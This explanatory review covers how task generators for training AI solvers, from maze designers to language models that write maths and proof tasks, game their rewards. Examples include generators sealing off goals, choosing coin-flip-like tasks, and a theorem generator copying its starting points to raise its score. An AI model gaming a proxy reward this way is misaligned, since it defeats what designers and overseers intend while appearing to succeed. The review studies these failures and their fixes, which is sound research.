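# How task generators game the objectives they are trained on: novelty, learnability and agent failure

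## What task generators are rewarded for, and how each reward can be gamed

A task generator is a program or model that writes training tasks for another learner, the solver. Designers use generators when human-written tasks run short. A solver that already gets every task right can learn nothing more from them. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) note in *LILO*, a paper on picking training questions for language models, that producing new ones of suitable difficulty takes human effort. Early generators laid out mazes for simulated agents. Recent ones are mostly language models that write mathematics questions, small programs, theorems to prove or software bugs to repair, often for a copy of the same model. Researchers call them proposers, challengers, conjecturers, teachers or adversaries.

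Designers steer a task generator by scoring each task it writes, for example on how often the solver fails it or how new it looks. The score is a proxy for what the designers want, a better solver, but a high score does not guarantee one. Generators have often drifted toward tasks that score well but teach the solver little.

### The loop of generator, solver and verifier

Suppose parents hire a tutor to prepare their daughter for an entrance exam. The tutor writes practice questions, the daughter answers them, and an answer key shows whether she was right. The tutor is the generator, the daughter is the solver, and the answer key is the verifier. In a computer system, the verifier may be a program run, a proof checker or a test suite. The target tasks are the questions on the exam itself, which the parents care about and the tutor does not write.

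*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a study of why such training breaks down, lists the steps of the loop for a generator of programming puzzles. With small changes, these steps also describe most of the recent systems.

1. The generator writes a task, here a short Python program and an input. The question is what the program prints.
2. A computer runs the program, and the output becomes the reference answer.
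3. A validity gate, a filter that decides which generated tasks may enter the training pool, admits the task or throws it out.
4. The solver attempts the task, and the verifier marks each attempt right or wrong.
5. Generator and solver each receive a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts both so that outputs which earned a high reward become more probable.

Then the loop starts again with a slightly different solver. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, a single language model fills both roles under two different prompts.

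Most generator rewards start from the solve rate, written p, which is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. Pu and colleagues estimate p from eight fresh attempts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model on optimisation problems it generates itself, does the same. Eight attempts give only a coarse estimate, in steps of 1/8 from 0 to 1.

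Designers want solve rates somewhere in the middle because of how the solver learns. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with little human input, describes a widely used method that scores each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in the group fails, or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the average and the solver gets no signal. Foster and colleagues show that most existing methods provably learn nothing from such questions.

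Partial credit reduces this problem, because the solver can earn some reward on a task it never completes (p = 0). *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, splits each task into checkpoints and rewards the solver for each one it reaches. By the end of training, about 22% of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% in a run without checkpoints.

### Specification gaming, one level above the agent

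Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. The usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that gives the example of a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

In that example the learner cheats at the task. With a generator, the solver can work honestly and the verifier can mark every answer correctly, but the training may still be worthless because the generator wrote the wrong tasks. Let T(θ) be the performance on the target tasks of a solver with parameters θ, and let θ′ be its parameters after it has trained on a generated task x. The designer wants tasks for which T(θ′) − T(θ) is large, but usually rewards the generator with some function of p(x) instead. That number doesn't depend on the target tasks or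 on anything that happens after training, and it comes from a task the generator wrote itself. Parents make the same mistake if they pay a tutor by the share of practice questions their daughter gets wrong, because the tutor then earns the most from questions with misprints.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on unexpected behaviour in AI systems, sorts such failures into two overlapping kinds: flawed rewards and environments with loopholes. When an ordinary agent exploits a loophole, the remedy is to repair the environment. But a task generator writes the solver's environment, so it can create a loophole and also be rewarded for it, and repairs have to limit what the generator can write.

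None of this requires intent. *AI Finds A Way* points out that an agent in such cases is often optimizing the objective exactly as specified. The problem can arise even if the generator doesn't learn. For example, an untrained generator might produce ten thousand tasks, a hundred of which contain an error that makes them impossible. If the solver sometimes gets each of the other tasks right, keeping the hundred tasks with the highest failure rate produces a training set made up entirely of tasks with errors.

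*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy can in principle be unhackable, but only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very strict, and it is easy to find tasks that violate it for every objective below. The same paper cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that more capable agents raised proxy reward while true reward fell. A more capable generator therefore may not fix a flawed proxy.

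### The objectives and their formulas

The simplest objective, used by Pu and colleagues, rewards the generator for the solver's failures, with reward 1 − p. Yang and colleagues write that a generator rewarded only for the solver's failures moves toward unsolvable noise, while one rewarded only for the solver's successes moves toward trivial tasks. For example, maze generators trained on failure alone produced mazes with no way through.

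A common version of this reward, according to *CompassPlay* (2026), gives 1 − p only when p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Impossible tasks then earn nothing, but the reward is highest for tasks the solver gets right once in eight attempts, so guessing games score well. If the solver has to guess the suit of a card drawn at random, it is right a quarter of the time, the chance of eight misses is about 10%, and the expected reward is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. A sound exercise that the solver gets right half the time earns about 0.5.

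Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the solver's score. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, a mathematical treatment of generators that build training environments, write it as

Reg(π, λ) = J(π*, λ) − J(π, λ),

where λ is the task, J the expected score, π the solver and π* the best possible solver for that task. An impossible task has zero regret, since the best solver fails it too. The trouble is that nobody has π* to hand. Practical systems replace it with a second agent's score, or with the best score the solver itself has ever reached on the task, and the replacement can go wrong. Regret may also refuse to shrink. Monette and colleagues give the example of a task, scored from 0 to 1, on which chance or hidden information keeps the solver from ever passing 0.7: its regret then stays at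 0.3 for good, and it looks like room for improvement where there is none.

Learnability scores reward intermediate solve rates. The best known is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It equals the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, so it measures how much the results of the solver's attempts differ, which the group comparison depends on. Another version, 1 − 2|p − ½|, rises and falls in straight lines and peaks at 1. *TTSR* (2026), a method in which a model writes variants of the questions it is trying to answer, uses 4s(1 − s), but its s is the share of answers that agree with the majority answer, because there is no answer key. If the solver guesses between two answers, the votes split about evenly and the reward is near its maximum, even if both answers are wrong.

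A band of solve rates is cruder still, because it treats all tasks inside the band alike and excludes the rest. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* keeps everything with 0 < p < 1, so it keeps a problem solved in seven of eight attempts but drops one solved in all eight. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a method for building new mathematics problems out of parts of old ones, keeps problems in what it calls a Goldilocks band. It also discards any combined problem that its weakest reference model solves too often, because without that rule the generator falls back on easy paraphrases. Its results suggest that problems chosen by a band can still differ in how much they improve a model. Starting from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, training on Goldilocks problems from a simpler method raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 5.6 points, while training on MagicBeanStalk's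 problems raised it by 8.6.

Learning progress comes closer to what designers want. It is the recent change in the solve rate, p(now) − p(before), and some systems use the absolute value so that the generator also returns to tasks the solver has begun to forget. A generator can still earn this reward with tasks that nobody cares about. To address this, SOAR, the system in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), trains a copy of the solver on a batch of generated questions and rewards the generator for the copy's gain in accuracy on real, hard target problems.

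SOAR's reward takes a lot of compute to measure. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for a coding model and needed sixteen separate training runs for each update of the generator, which gave at most four distinct reward values to share among 256 candidate tasks. The model's coding accuracy fell from 47% to 42%. This was one short run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it does not refute Sundaram and colleagues, but it does show how coarse the reward becomes when each measurement requires so much training.

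*CompassPlay* proposes an estimate that needs less compute. It computes the direction in which training on a generated task would push the solver's parameters and the direction that would reduce the solver's error on reference problems, then rewards the generator for the cosine between the two. On coding tasks, this beat the guarded failure reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics. The reward failed on theorem proving, where the generator received a solved theorem as a starting point and the proof of that theorem served as the reference. Copying the theorem gave the closest alignment with its proof, and so the highest reward. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible tasks were near copies of their starting points, many with only the names changed.

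A novelty reward is the natural answer to copying. Against an archive A of earlier tasks it is usually some version of

novelty(x) = 1 − (greatest similarity between x and any task in A).

*CompassPlay* compares each task only with its own starting theorem, dividing the number of word-pieces the two statements share by the number that appear in either. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor based on this comparison kept copies below 0.5% for the rest of training. A generator rewarded only for novelty wrote no near copies, but its solver proved on average 7.9 fewer target theorems than one trained with the plain failure reward. The combined reward led to 13.6 more than the plain failure reward. These differences are small among 3,323 targets and come from single runs, though their direction is as expected. Similarity of wording is also a poor measure of similarity of skill. Adding 17 sheep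 to 25 sheep and adding a 25-dollar tip to a 17-dollar bill share few words, but a child who can do one can do the other.

An interestingness reward is meant to capture what word counts miss. A judge, usually a language model, compares the task with earlier ones and outputs I(x, A), which is 1 if the task seems new and worth learning and 0 if not. Yang and colleagues cite OMNI-EPIC, a system that writes simulated environments as code and uses such a judge to screen them. The reward is only as good as the judge's assessments, and a generator trained on it will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. In one theorem-proving system, the conjectures grew convoluted without becoming useful.

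All of these objectives can also lead a generator to write only one kind of task, because always writing the highest-scoring kind maximizes the expected score. Researchers call this topic collapse. Monette and colleagues guard against it by adding an entropy term, a bonus for spreading probability over many tasks. However, the bonus doesn't make any of the available tasks more worth learning.

### Several meanings of "learnability"

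Monette and colleagues define learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. Sundaram and colleagues use the word for a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds about half the time. Yang and colleagues use it for any signal that favours tasks that are neither trivial nor effectively unsolvable. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses "learnable frontier" in roughly the same sense as Yang and colleagues.

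*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines novelty and learnability differently, in terms of an observer who tries to predict a system's next output. The output is learnable if seeing a longer history makes it more predictable, and novel if there is always a less predictable output still to come. The paper gives the example of a television showing random static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, it holds nothing new. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the output becomes novel again but is no longer learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The paper treats interestingness as the observer's choice of what to try to predict.

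In plain English, a task is learnable if practice makes the learner better at it. A task can have a high p(1 − p) without being learnable in this sense, as a small calculation shows.

### Four tasks under each formula

Suppose the tutor from earlier asks the daughter four questions. She always gets the first one right (p = 1) and never gets the misprinted one right (p = 0). The third is a valid fractions exercise at her frontier, which she solves half the time now and will solve reliably with practice. The last asks her to call a coin that the tutor tosses afresh for each attempt. She is right half the time there too, but practice will not change that. The coin flip is an extreme case of an ambiguous task, one with no single correct answer, so training cannot make the solver reliably right.

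Suppose training raises p on the fractions exercise from 0.5 to 0.9. The exercise starts inside the table's band of 0.25 to 0.75 and ends above it. Learning progress needs two measurements, so it has no value for the exercise before training.

| Reward | Trivial, p = 1 | Unsolvable, p = 0 | Frontier, p = 0.5 | Frontier after training, p = 0.9 | Coin flip, p = 0.5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
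| Failure, 1 − p | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| True regret | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Best return seen minus average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 − 2·abs(p − ½) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Band of solve rates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True learning progress | 0 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absolute change between two estimates of 8 attempts | 0 | 0 | – | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

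Rewarding failure gives the misprint the highest score. Every other reward in the table gives it nothing, which is why designers moved to them, but most of them can still be gamed with the coin. Before training, p(1 − p) gives the coin and the fractions exercise the same score. After training, the coin scores 0.25 and the exercise 0.09. The more the solver learns from sound tasks, the less reward the generator gets for them, while tasks that teach the solver nothing keep their value. The generator therefore comes to favour tasks that no solver can learn, such as programming puzzles whose output changes from one run to the next.

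The coin task has a true regret of zero, because even the best possible guesser scores 0.5 on average. But the working estimate of regret is the best return seen minus the average return, which is about 0.5 here, because the solver almost certainly wins at least one of its eight tosses and so has a best return of 1. The coin therefore appears to offer as much room for improvement as the fractions exercise did on the first day.

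True learning progress gives the right result in every column, but no system observes it directly. Two estimates of the coin's solve rate, each from eight tosses, differ by about 0.2 on average by chance. Once the solve rate on the fractions exercise has settled at 0.9, two estimates of it differ by only about 0.11, so the coin again appears to show more learning progress. Using 32 attempts per estimate, four times as many, would reduce the coin's false progress to about 0.1. Dropping the absolute value makes the errors cancel on average, but a generator that keeps the highest-scoring tasks each week will still select tasks that scored high by chance.

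The table leaves out novelty and interestingness because neither depends on p. A task that asks the agent to guess a coin flip scores as new if its wording is new, and so does a task with a new misprint.

### A test for gaming

The sign of gaming is that the generator's reward rises during optimization while performance on target tasks does not. Poor tasks alone are not evidence of gaming, because language models write misprinted and repetitive questions even before they are trained to write questions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is stricter and requires that optimization degrade the true objective. For a generator, a lack of improvement is enough, because the generated tasks are meant to improve performance. The survey also notes that the proxy and quality tend to agree early in training, so gaming may become visible only in a longer run.

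The test needs care because a reward based on p changes with the solver. If the solver gets worse, 1 − p rises even though the generator has not changed, and an excellent generator's reward may fall if the solver improves quickly. The clearest evidence comes from paired runs that differ only in the generator's reward, with the target tasks held out of both.

Sundaram and colleagues tested such a pair with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. One generator was rewarded for measured gains on those problems, the other for questions that the solver got right about half the time. The second generator's questions were about 70% less varied than the untrained model's, and it produced worse solvers, some of which collapsed in training. Yet 55% of its questions came with a correct answer, compared with 33% of the questions that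 had produced the first generator's best gains, so an audit of task quality alone would have picked the wrong generator.

In other cases, gaming is a matter of degree, and how serious it looks depends on the baseline. The theorem copier in *CompassPlay* was plainly exploiting its reward, since 71% of its output at round 115 was near copies. Yet its solver had proved on average 3.1 more target theorems than the failure reward's solver, compared with 13.6 more under the repaired reward. Copying therefore removed most of the possible gain but did not stop progress.

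A generator with no reward of its own is often the most informative baseline. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, the model scored 56.9% on coding benchmarks when the generator was trained on the guarded failure reward, and 55.0% when only the solver's answers earned reward. On mathematics, it scored 47.7% with the generator reward and 48.0% without it. The version without the reward ran only once, so a gap of that size means little, but the mathematics scores give no sign that rewarding the generator for difficulty helped.

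## Maze designers that made unsolvable mazes, and the switch to rewarding regret

Researchers often test new generator rewards on mazes because they take little compute to simulate and their faults are easy to see. The usual test bed is Minigrid, which Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. A generator creates each maze, called a level, by placing walls, a goal and a starting point on a small grid, commonly 13 by 13 cells. The solver sees only the five-by-five patch in front of it and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. The reward is 1 − 0.9(T/T_max), where T is the number of steps it took and T_max is the step limit.

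The simplest generator for such a grid earns the negative of the solver's score. Researchers call it a minimax adversary, because the solver maximizes the same score that the generator minimizes:

max_π min_x J(π, x),

where π is the solver, x the level and J the expected score. The cheapest way to win this game is to seal off the goal. A goal in the corner of the grid has only two open neighbours, so two walls are enough, and the solver then scores zero however well it plays. The generator cannot do better than that, and further training only makes it repeat the trick more often, while the solver learns nothing.

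*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports that minimax training often leads to unsolvable environments. The main alternative at the time was domain randomization, which draws each level at random. Random generation does not favor levels the solver fails, but it also cannot build structured levels or adjust their difficulty as the solver improves. Dennis and colleagues kept the learning generator and changed its reward.

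### PAIRED: rewarding the gap between two agents

Their method is PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the solver. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels, and its success raises the generator's reward. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), who later tried to repair the method in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, describe one round of training as follows.

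1. The generator builds a level.
2. The solver plays it and learns from the result.
3. The antagonist plays the same level and learns in the same way.
4. The program subtracts the solver's score from the antagonist's. The difference serves as the estimate of regret.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator so that levels with a large difference become more probable.

An example using Minigrid's scoring rule illustrates this change. Suppose the antagonist needs 10% of the step limit to cross an open room, 20% to solve a short maze and 80% to solve a long one, while the solver matches it in the open room but fails both mazes.

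| Level | Solver's score | Antagonist's score | Minimax reward | PAIRED reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The minimax adversary gets the same reward for the sealed goal as for either maze, but the sealed goal is the safer choice because the solver can never learn to reach it. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for the sealed goal because the antagonist also fails to reach it.

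The designer also gets a larger reward for the short maze than for the long one, as intended. Mediratta and colleagues explain that, under certain assumptions, regret favours the simplest levels that the solver cannot yet solve. Once the solver has learned the short maze, the gap on that maze closes and the designer is rewarded only for harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the contest settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the solver has the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Mead and colleagues add that if no failure scores higher than a success, such a solver must be able to solve every solvable level. If the solver failed one, the generator could get a higher reward by building that level.

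### An older remedy: the proposer goes first

Three years before PAIRED, *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) used a more direct way to rule out impossible tasks: the proposer, Alice, has to perform each task before she can set it. She acts in the environment for a while and stops. Then Bob, who controls the same body, must either undo what she did or, if the environment can be reset, reach the same end state from the same start. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. Alice's reward is the number of extra steps Bob takes compared with her, so she does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for him.

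Alice's moves show that a repeat task is possible. They also show that an undo task is possible if actions are reversible. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that in simple environments, if both agents play optimally under these rewards, they can travel between any two reachable states as efficiently as possible. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn more reward by setting it as a task.

They tried the method on a StarCraft task, training marine units, where it greatly sped up learning and ended with better performance than a method that rewards visits to rarely seen states. The comparison counts only episodes of the marine task, not the episodes Alice and Bob spent setting each other tasks, so it understates the total training the method needed.

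Asymmetric self-play checks that each task is possible before Bob attempts it. PAIRED only removes the generator's reward for impossible tasks, so the generator can still build sealed mazes, and may build many early in training. However, it can also design layouts that no agent has walked through, while Alice can only set tasks that she can do herself in the environment she is given.

### How the gap went wrong in practice

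Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED's environments grew steadily more complex and that its solvers did better in highly unfamiliar ones. Later comparisons favoured other methods. Mediratta and colleagues trained solvers on grids with 25 walls and tested them on twelve unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method. PAIRED's solvers succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 64% for solvers trained with Robust PLR, which draws mazes at random and trains on the ones with the highest estimated regret. Mead and colleagues found PAIRED about level with domain randomization on ordinary mazes.

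The generator does poorly partly because its own learning problem is hard. It must set more than 169 parameters before it receives a reward, and both agents keep changing while it learns. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs, it settled early on a narrow range of designs. When they let it use up to 60 walls, its mazes became emptier during training.

The gap can also stay wide because the solver fails to learn even simple tasks. In a car-racing game, the generator designed tracks by placing twelve control points. The antagonist took an early lead and the solver never caught up. The tracks became much simpler after about two million training steps, but after five million the solver still could not complete simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy. The generator kept earning reward from this gap throughout.

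The antagonist's performance showed that every one of those simple tracks was solvable. But a performance gap between two agents does not show that the weaker one can catch up by practising on that track. Both agents used the same learning algorithm on the same levels, so the early order of levels was apparently enough to leave one of them stuck.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two fixes. An entropy bonus for the generator and both agents raised the average on the twelve mazes from 24% to 45%. When they also trained the solver to imitate the antagonist, an idea from later work on asymmetric self-play, the average reached 59%. Imitation alone gave 18%, no better than the original. On car racing, the best combination beat Robust PLR.

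Neither repair helps with a level that the antagonist cannot solve. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random layouts the solver can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. PAIRED's solvers did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the solver, so it probably hasn't learned to use a key either. If it hasn't, the generator gets no reward for a maze that requires one, just as it gets none for a sealed maze.

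### Estimating regret from the solver alone

Many researchers stopped training the generator and selected levels instead. In prioritized level replay, or PLR, a program generates levels at random, a formula scores them and the solver trains on those with the highest scores. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels that have scored well. Both methods need an estimate of regret that does not depend on a second agent. They usually take it from the solver's value function, V(s_t), which predicts the reward the solver will still earn from the situation s_t.

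Positive value loss (PVL) measures how much better the solver does than it predicted. At each step, the surprise δ is the reward received plus the (discounted) new prediction, minus the old prediction. PVL adds up the surprises from each step onward, replaces any negative total with zero, and averages the results over the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} d^(k−t) δ_k),

where T is the length of the episode and d is a factor between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to distant surprises. A solver that expects 0.3 and earns 0.9 therefore raises the score, while one that expects 0.9 and earns nothing does not. As Mead and colleagues remark, this fits badly with the idea of regret, although PVL has worked well in experiments.

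Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is closer to the definition. It starts from R_max, the solver's best score so far on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

If the solver once scored 0.8 on a maze but its predictions now average 0.2, the maze scores 0.6. If the solver has never reached the goal, R_max is zero and the maze scores zero, even if it is hard but solvable.

Both formulas tend to give low scores to unsolvable levels. But Mead and colleagues cite *No Regrets* by Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) for the finding that, in practice, the scores favour levels the solver already completes with high probability. The scores were meant to identify levels where the solver could still improve, yet the highest-scoring levels often leave it little room to do so. Rutherford and colleagues instead score levels by p(1 − p), where p is the solver's probability of completing the level,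 and train on the highest-scoring ones. Estimating p takes many more attempts per level.

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in three settings. The third is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the average solve rate on hand-designed test levels over eight training runs.

| Selection of training levels | Mazes | Mazes with key and door | Sokoban |
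|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| p(1 − p) | 88% | 68% | 2% |

p(1 − p) did best on both kinds of maze. In the key mazes, both estimates of regret did worse than no selection, so they were evidently steering the solver away from the levels that needed the key. The ranking changed in Sokoban, where p(1 − p) did hardly better than chance. One unreachable box makes a Sokoban level impossible, and most random levels are impossible. These results support using p(1 − p) for mazes, but don't show that it is a safe choice for other tasks.

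### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Even a perfect estimate of regret can mislead a generator. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a T-shaped maze. The solver walks up a corridor and turns left or right. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the solver cannot see which. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one.

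In a T-maze, a solver that always turns left has zero regret when the goal is on the left and a regret of 2 when it is on the right. A solver that turns at random has an expected score of 0, against a best possible score of 1, so its regret is 1.0 wherever the goal is. No policy has a lower worst-case regret. The generator can also set ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Even a solver that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 on them. The generator therefore does best by setting only T-mazes, half with the goal on each side, and the solver may never learn to find its way through a maze.

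This differs from the tutor's coin toss, which had a true regret of zero because nobody can predict a fresh toss. In a T-maze the goal has a fixed location, and the best policy for that particular level goes straight to it. Regret therefore compares the solver with a policy tailored to the goal's location, which is information the solver has no way to get.

Beukman and colleagues call the result regret stagnation. The solver has met the theory's goal by reaching the lowest worst-case regret available, although it could still improve on every ordinary maze. They tested this by giving Robust PLR the exact regret of each level, to rule out estimation errors. Robust PLR trained the solver almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the solver did poorly on ordinary test mazes. When the generator could instead blindfold the solver, by setting everything it saw to zero, it was blindfolded in nearly all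 the training levels. These solvers still solved many of the test mazes.

In their lever game, the solver has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. If the level reveals the correct lever, the solver earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. If the level hides it, the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess on a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average, while a policy that knew the answer would earn 10. Regret on hidden levels therefore cannot fall below about 19.7, while regret on a revealed level is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Its solver guessed correctly on about one in 64 of them, the best possible rate, but it also failed on levels that revealed the correct lever.

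The proposed fix, ReMiDi, uses a series of generators. The first trains with the solver as usual until their competition roughly settles. ReMiDi then freezes the solver's behavior in every situation that can arise on that generator's levels. A second generator starts from scratch and may choose only levels that the solver can tell apart from the earlier ones. The solver learns only from the parts of an episode that look different, and the process repeats. Once one generator has used the T-mazes, no other T-maze qualifies, so the next generator chooses ordinary mazes.

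Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage preserves the solver's regret on earlier levels and cannot worsen its highest regret on the rest. In the lever game, ReMiDi's solver performed perfectly whenever the level revealed the answer. They also tested simulated robots that could face either a walking task or a high-stakes guess. A four-legged robot scored 257 at walking when trained with ReMiDi and −50 when trained with Robust PLR. The three other robot bodies also did better with ReMiDi.

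Minimizing worst-case regret separately in every situation the solver can meet can greatly increase its regret. Suppose a solver sees a signal that is right 99% of the time and must bet $100 on what it indicates. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average, $2 less than a bettor who knew the answer. If it considers only the moment of the bet and guards equally against both possibilities, it tosses a coin, wins nothing on average, and its regret rises to $100. ReMiDi avoids this by never changing decisions that earlier levels depend on.

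The method requires knowing which situations can arise on earlier levels, which is easy in a deterministic maze but hard in most other environments. The rule also depends on how levels look to the solver. The T-mazes in the experiment differed only in ways the solver never saw. If a generator could give each T-maze a new colour, each one might count as a new level, and a few stages would not exhaust them.

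Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can master all the levels. In others, crude estimates of regret partly hide the problem. The MaxMC estimate, for example, is high on a T-maze only after the solver has guessed right. They expect the problem to matter more as estimates of regret improve.

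### A convergence proof, and what it covers

PAIRED's guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, and Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one, because its generator and its solver are both neural networks. Their 2025 framework replaces the generator network with a list of probabilities, y, one for each level in a buffer. If s is the list of the levels' scores, the generator maximizes

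y·s + αH(y),

where αH(y) is their entropy bonus and α sets its weight. This problem has a single best answer for any given solver. If the generator also learns much faster than the solver, a proof shows that training reaches a policy that small changes can no longer improve by much.

The proof covers the plain failure reward as well as regret. A convergence guarantee removes the instability seen in PAIRED, but it does not ensure that the reward is a good one. If the generator were rewarded for failure and the buffer were full of sealed mazes, training would provably converge, and the solver would learn nothing.

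The entropy bonus offers some protection against stagnation. For fixed scores, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(s/α). With α = 0.1, a T-maze with a regret of 1.0 appears about 2.7 times as often as an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9. Once the solver completes the ordinary maze half the time, that maze's regret has fallen to 0.45 and the T-maze appears about 245 times as often. The bonus therefore helps much less once the solver has begun to learn. A larger α would spread practice more evenly, but it would also make selection more random.

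The proof does not cover p(1 − p), because the solver's loss under that score is not the generator's gain. The versions that Monette and colleagues ran also depart from the proof's assumptions, for instance by replacing low-scoring levels during training. Even so, p(1 − p) did better than regret on XLand-Minigrid, a harder family of grid tasks, where the new method clearly beat earlier ones only when it used p(1 − p). On ordinary Minigrid, where a program can compute regret exactly, regret produced the more robust solvers, most visibly on the hardest solvable levels.

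They had to adapt p(1 − p) for games with graded scores. The natural substitute is the spread of the solver's scores on a level, but in several environments the spread was large on levels where the solver did very badly. They therefore multiply the spread by a bell curve centred on the average score across the buffer, which lowers the value of levels with scores far from that average.

### A penalty for levels never solved

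In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed an estimate meant to find the hard levels that PVL and MaxMC miss. They call it Maximised Negative Advantage, or MNA. PVL counts moments when things go better than the solver predicted, while MNA counts moments when they go worse. In a maze, where all reward comes at the end, and ignoring discounting, the score for a stretch of n steps that ends before the goal is

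max(V(s_t), …, V(s_{t+n})) − V(s_{t+n}).

Suppose the solver's prediction starts at 0.3, rises to 0.8 when it picks up the key, and falls to 0.1 as it wanders away from the door. The score for that stretch is 0.7, the drop from 0.8 to 0.1, because the solver reached a position it valued at 0.8 and did not use it. MNA averages such scores over stretches of different lengths and the whole episode.

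The estimate is only as accurate as the solver's predictions. If the solver sees a goal through a gap it can never pass, it may predict a high reward every time and never collect it, so an impossible maze may score highly. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the solver has never solved.

With this rule, MNA raised PLR's solve rate on the key mazes from 29% with MaxMC to 84%, and ACCEL's from 72% to 90%. On Sokoban, MNA did not improve on MaxMC with PLR, and it did much worse with ACCEL, solving 21% of levels against MaxMC's 51%. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may suit settings where most solvable random levels are already difficult.

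They also used MNA to train a generator, DEGen, which fills in each part of the maze only when it comes into the solver's view. The generator is rewarded throughout the episode, which makes it easier to link rewards to particular walls or doors. On the largest key mazes, 21 by 21 cells, DEGen's solvers succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, which also used MNA. At 17 by 17 cells, DEGen scored 78% and PLR 77%, but DEGen's training took roughly four times as long.

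When Mead and colleagues trained the same generator on PVL or MaxMC, the solvers did no better than those trained on random levels, and generally did worse. Yet PLR with MaxMC had beaten random levels on ordinary mazes. PLR can only select from randomly generated levels, which limits how far it can exploit a flaw in the score, while a generator trained on the score can keep building levels that exploit the flaw.

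The penalty for unsolved levels also has a drawback, because it treats levels that were never solved as unsolvable. This matters most for hard levels. If the solver has a 5% chance of completing a level, it fails all of eight independent attempts about 66% of the time. At a 1% chance, it does so about 92% of the time. Most such levels would score zero after eight attempts, although they may include the ones that require a new skill, such as using a key. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing the 5% level falls to about 8%, but scoring each level takes about six times as many attempts.

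The penalty also brings back part of the problem that MNA was meant to fix. MaxMC can identify a hard level only after at least one high-scoring attempt. MNA with the penalty needs only one success, however slow, and the key mazes suggest that this weaker requirement makes a real difference. But a level that the solver can't yet complete still gets no credit. PAIRED has the same problem when the antagonist fails, as does p(1 − p) when p is zero.

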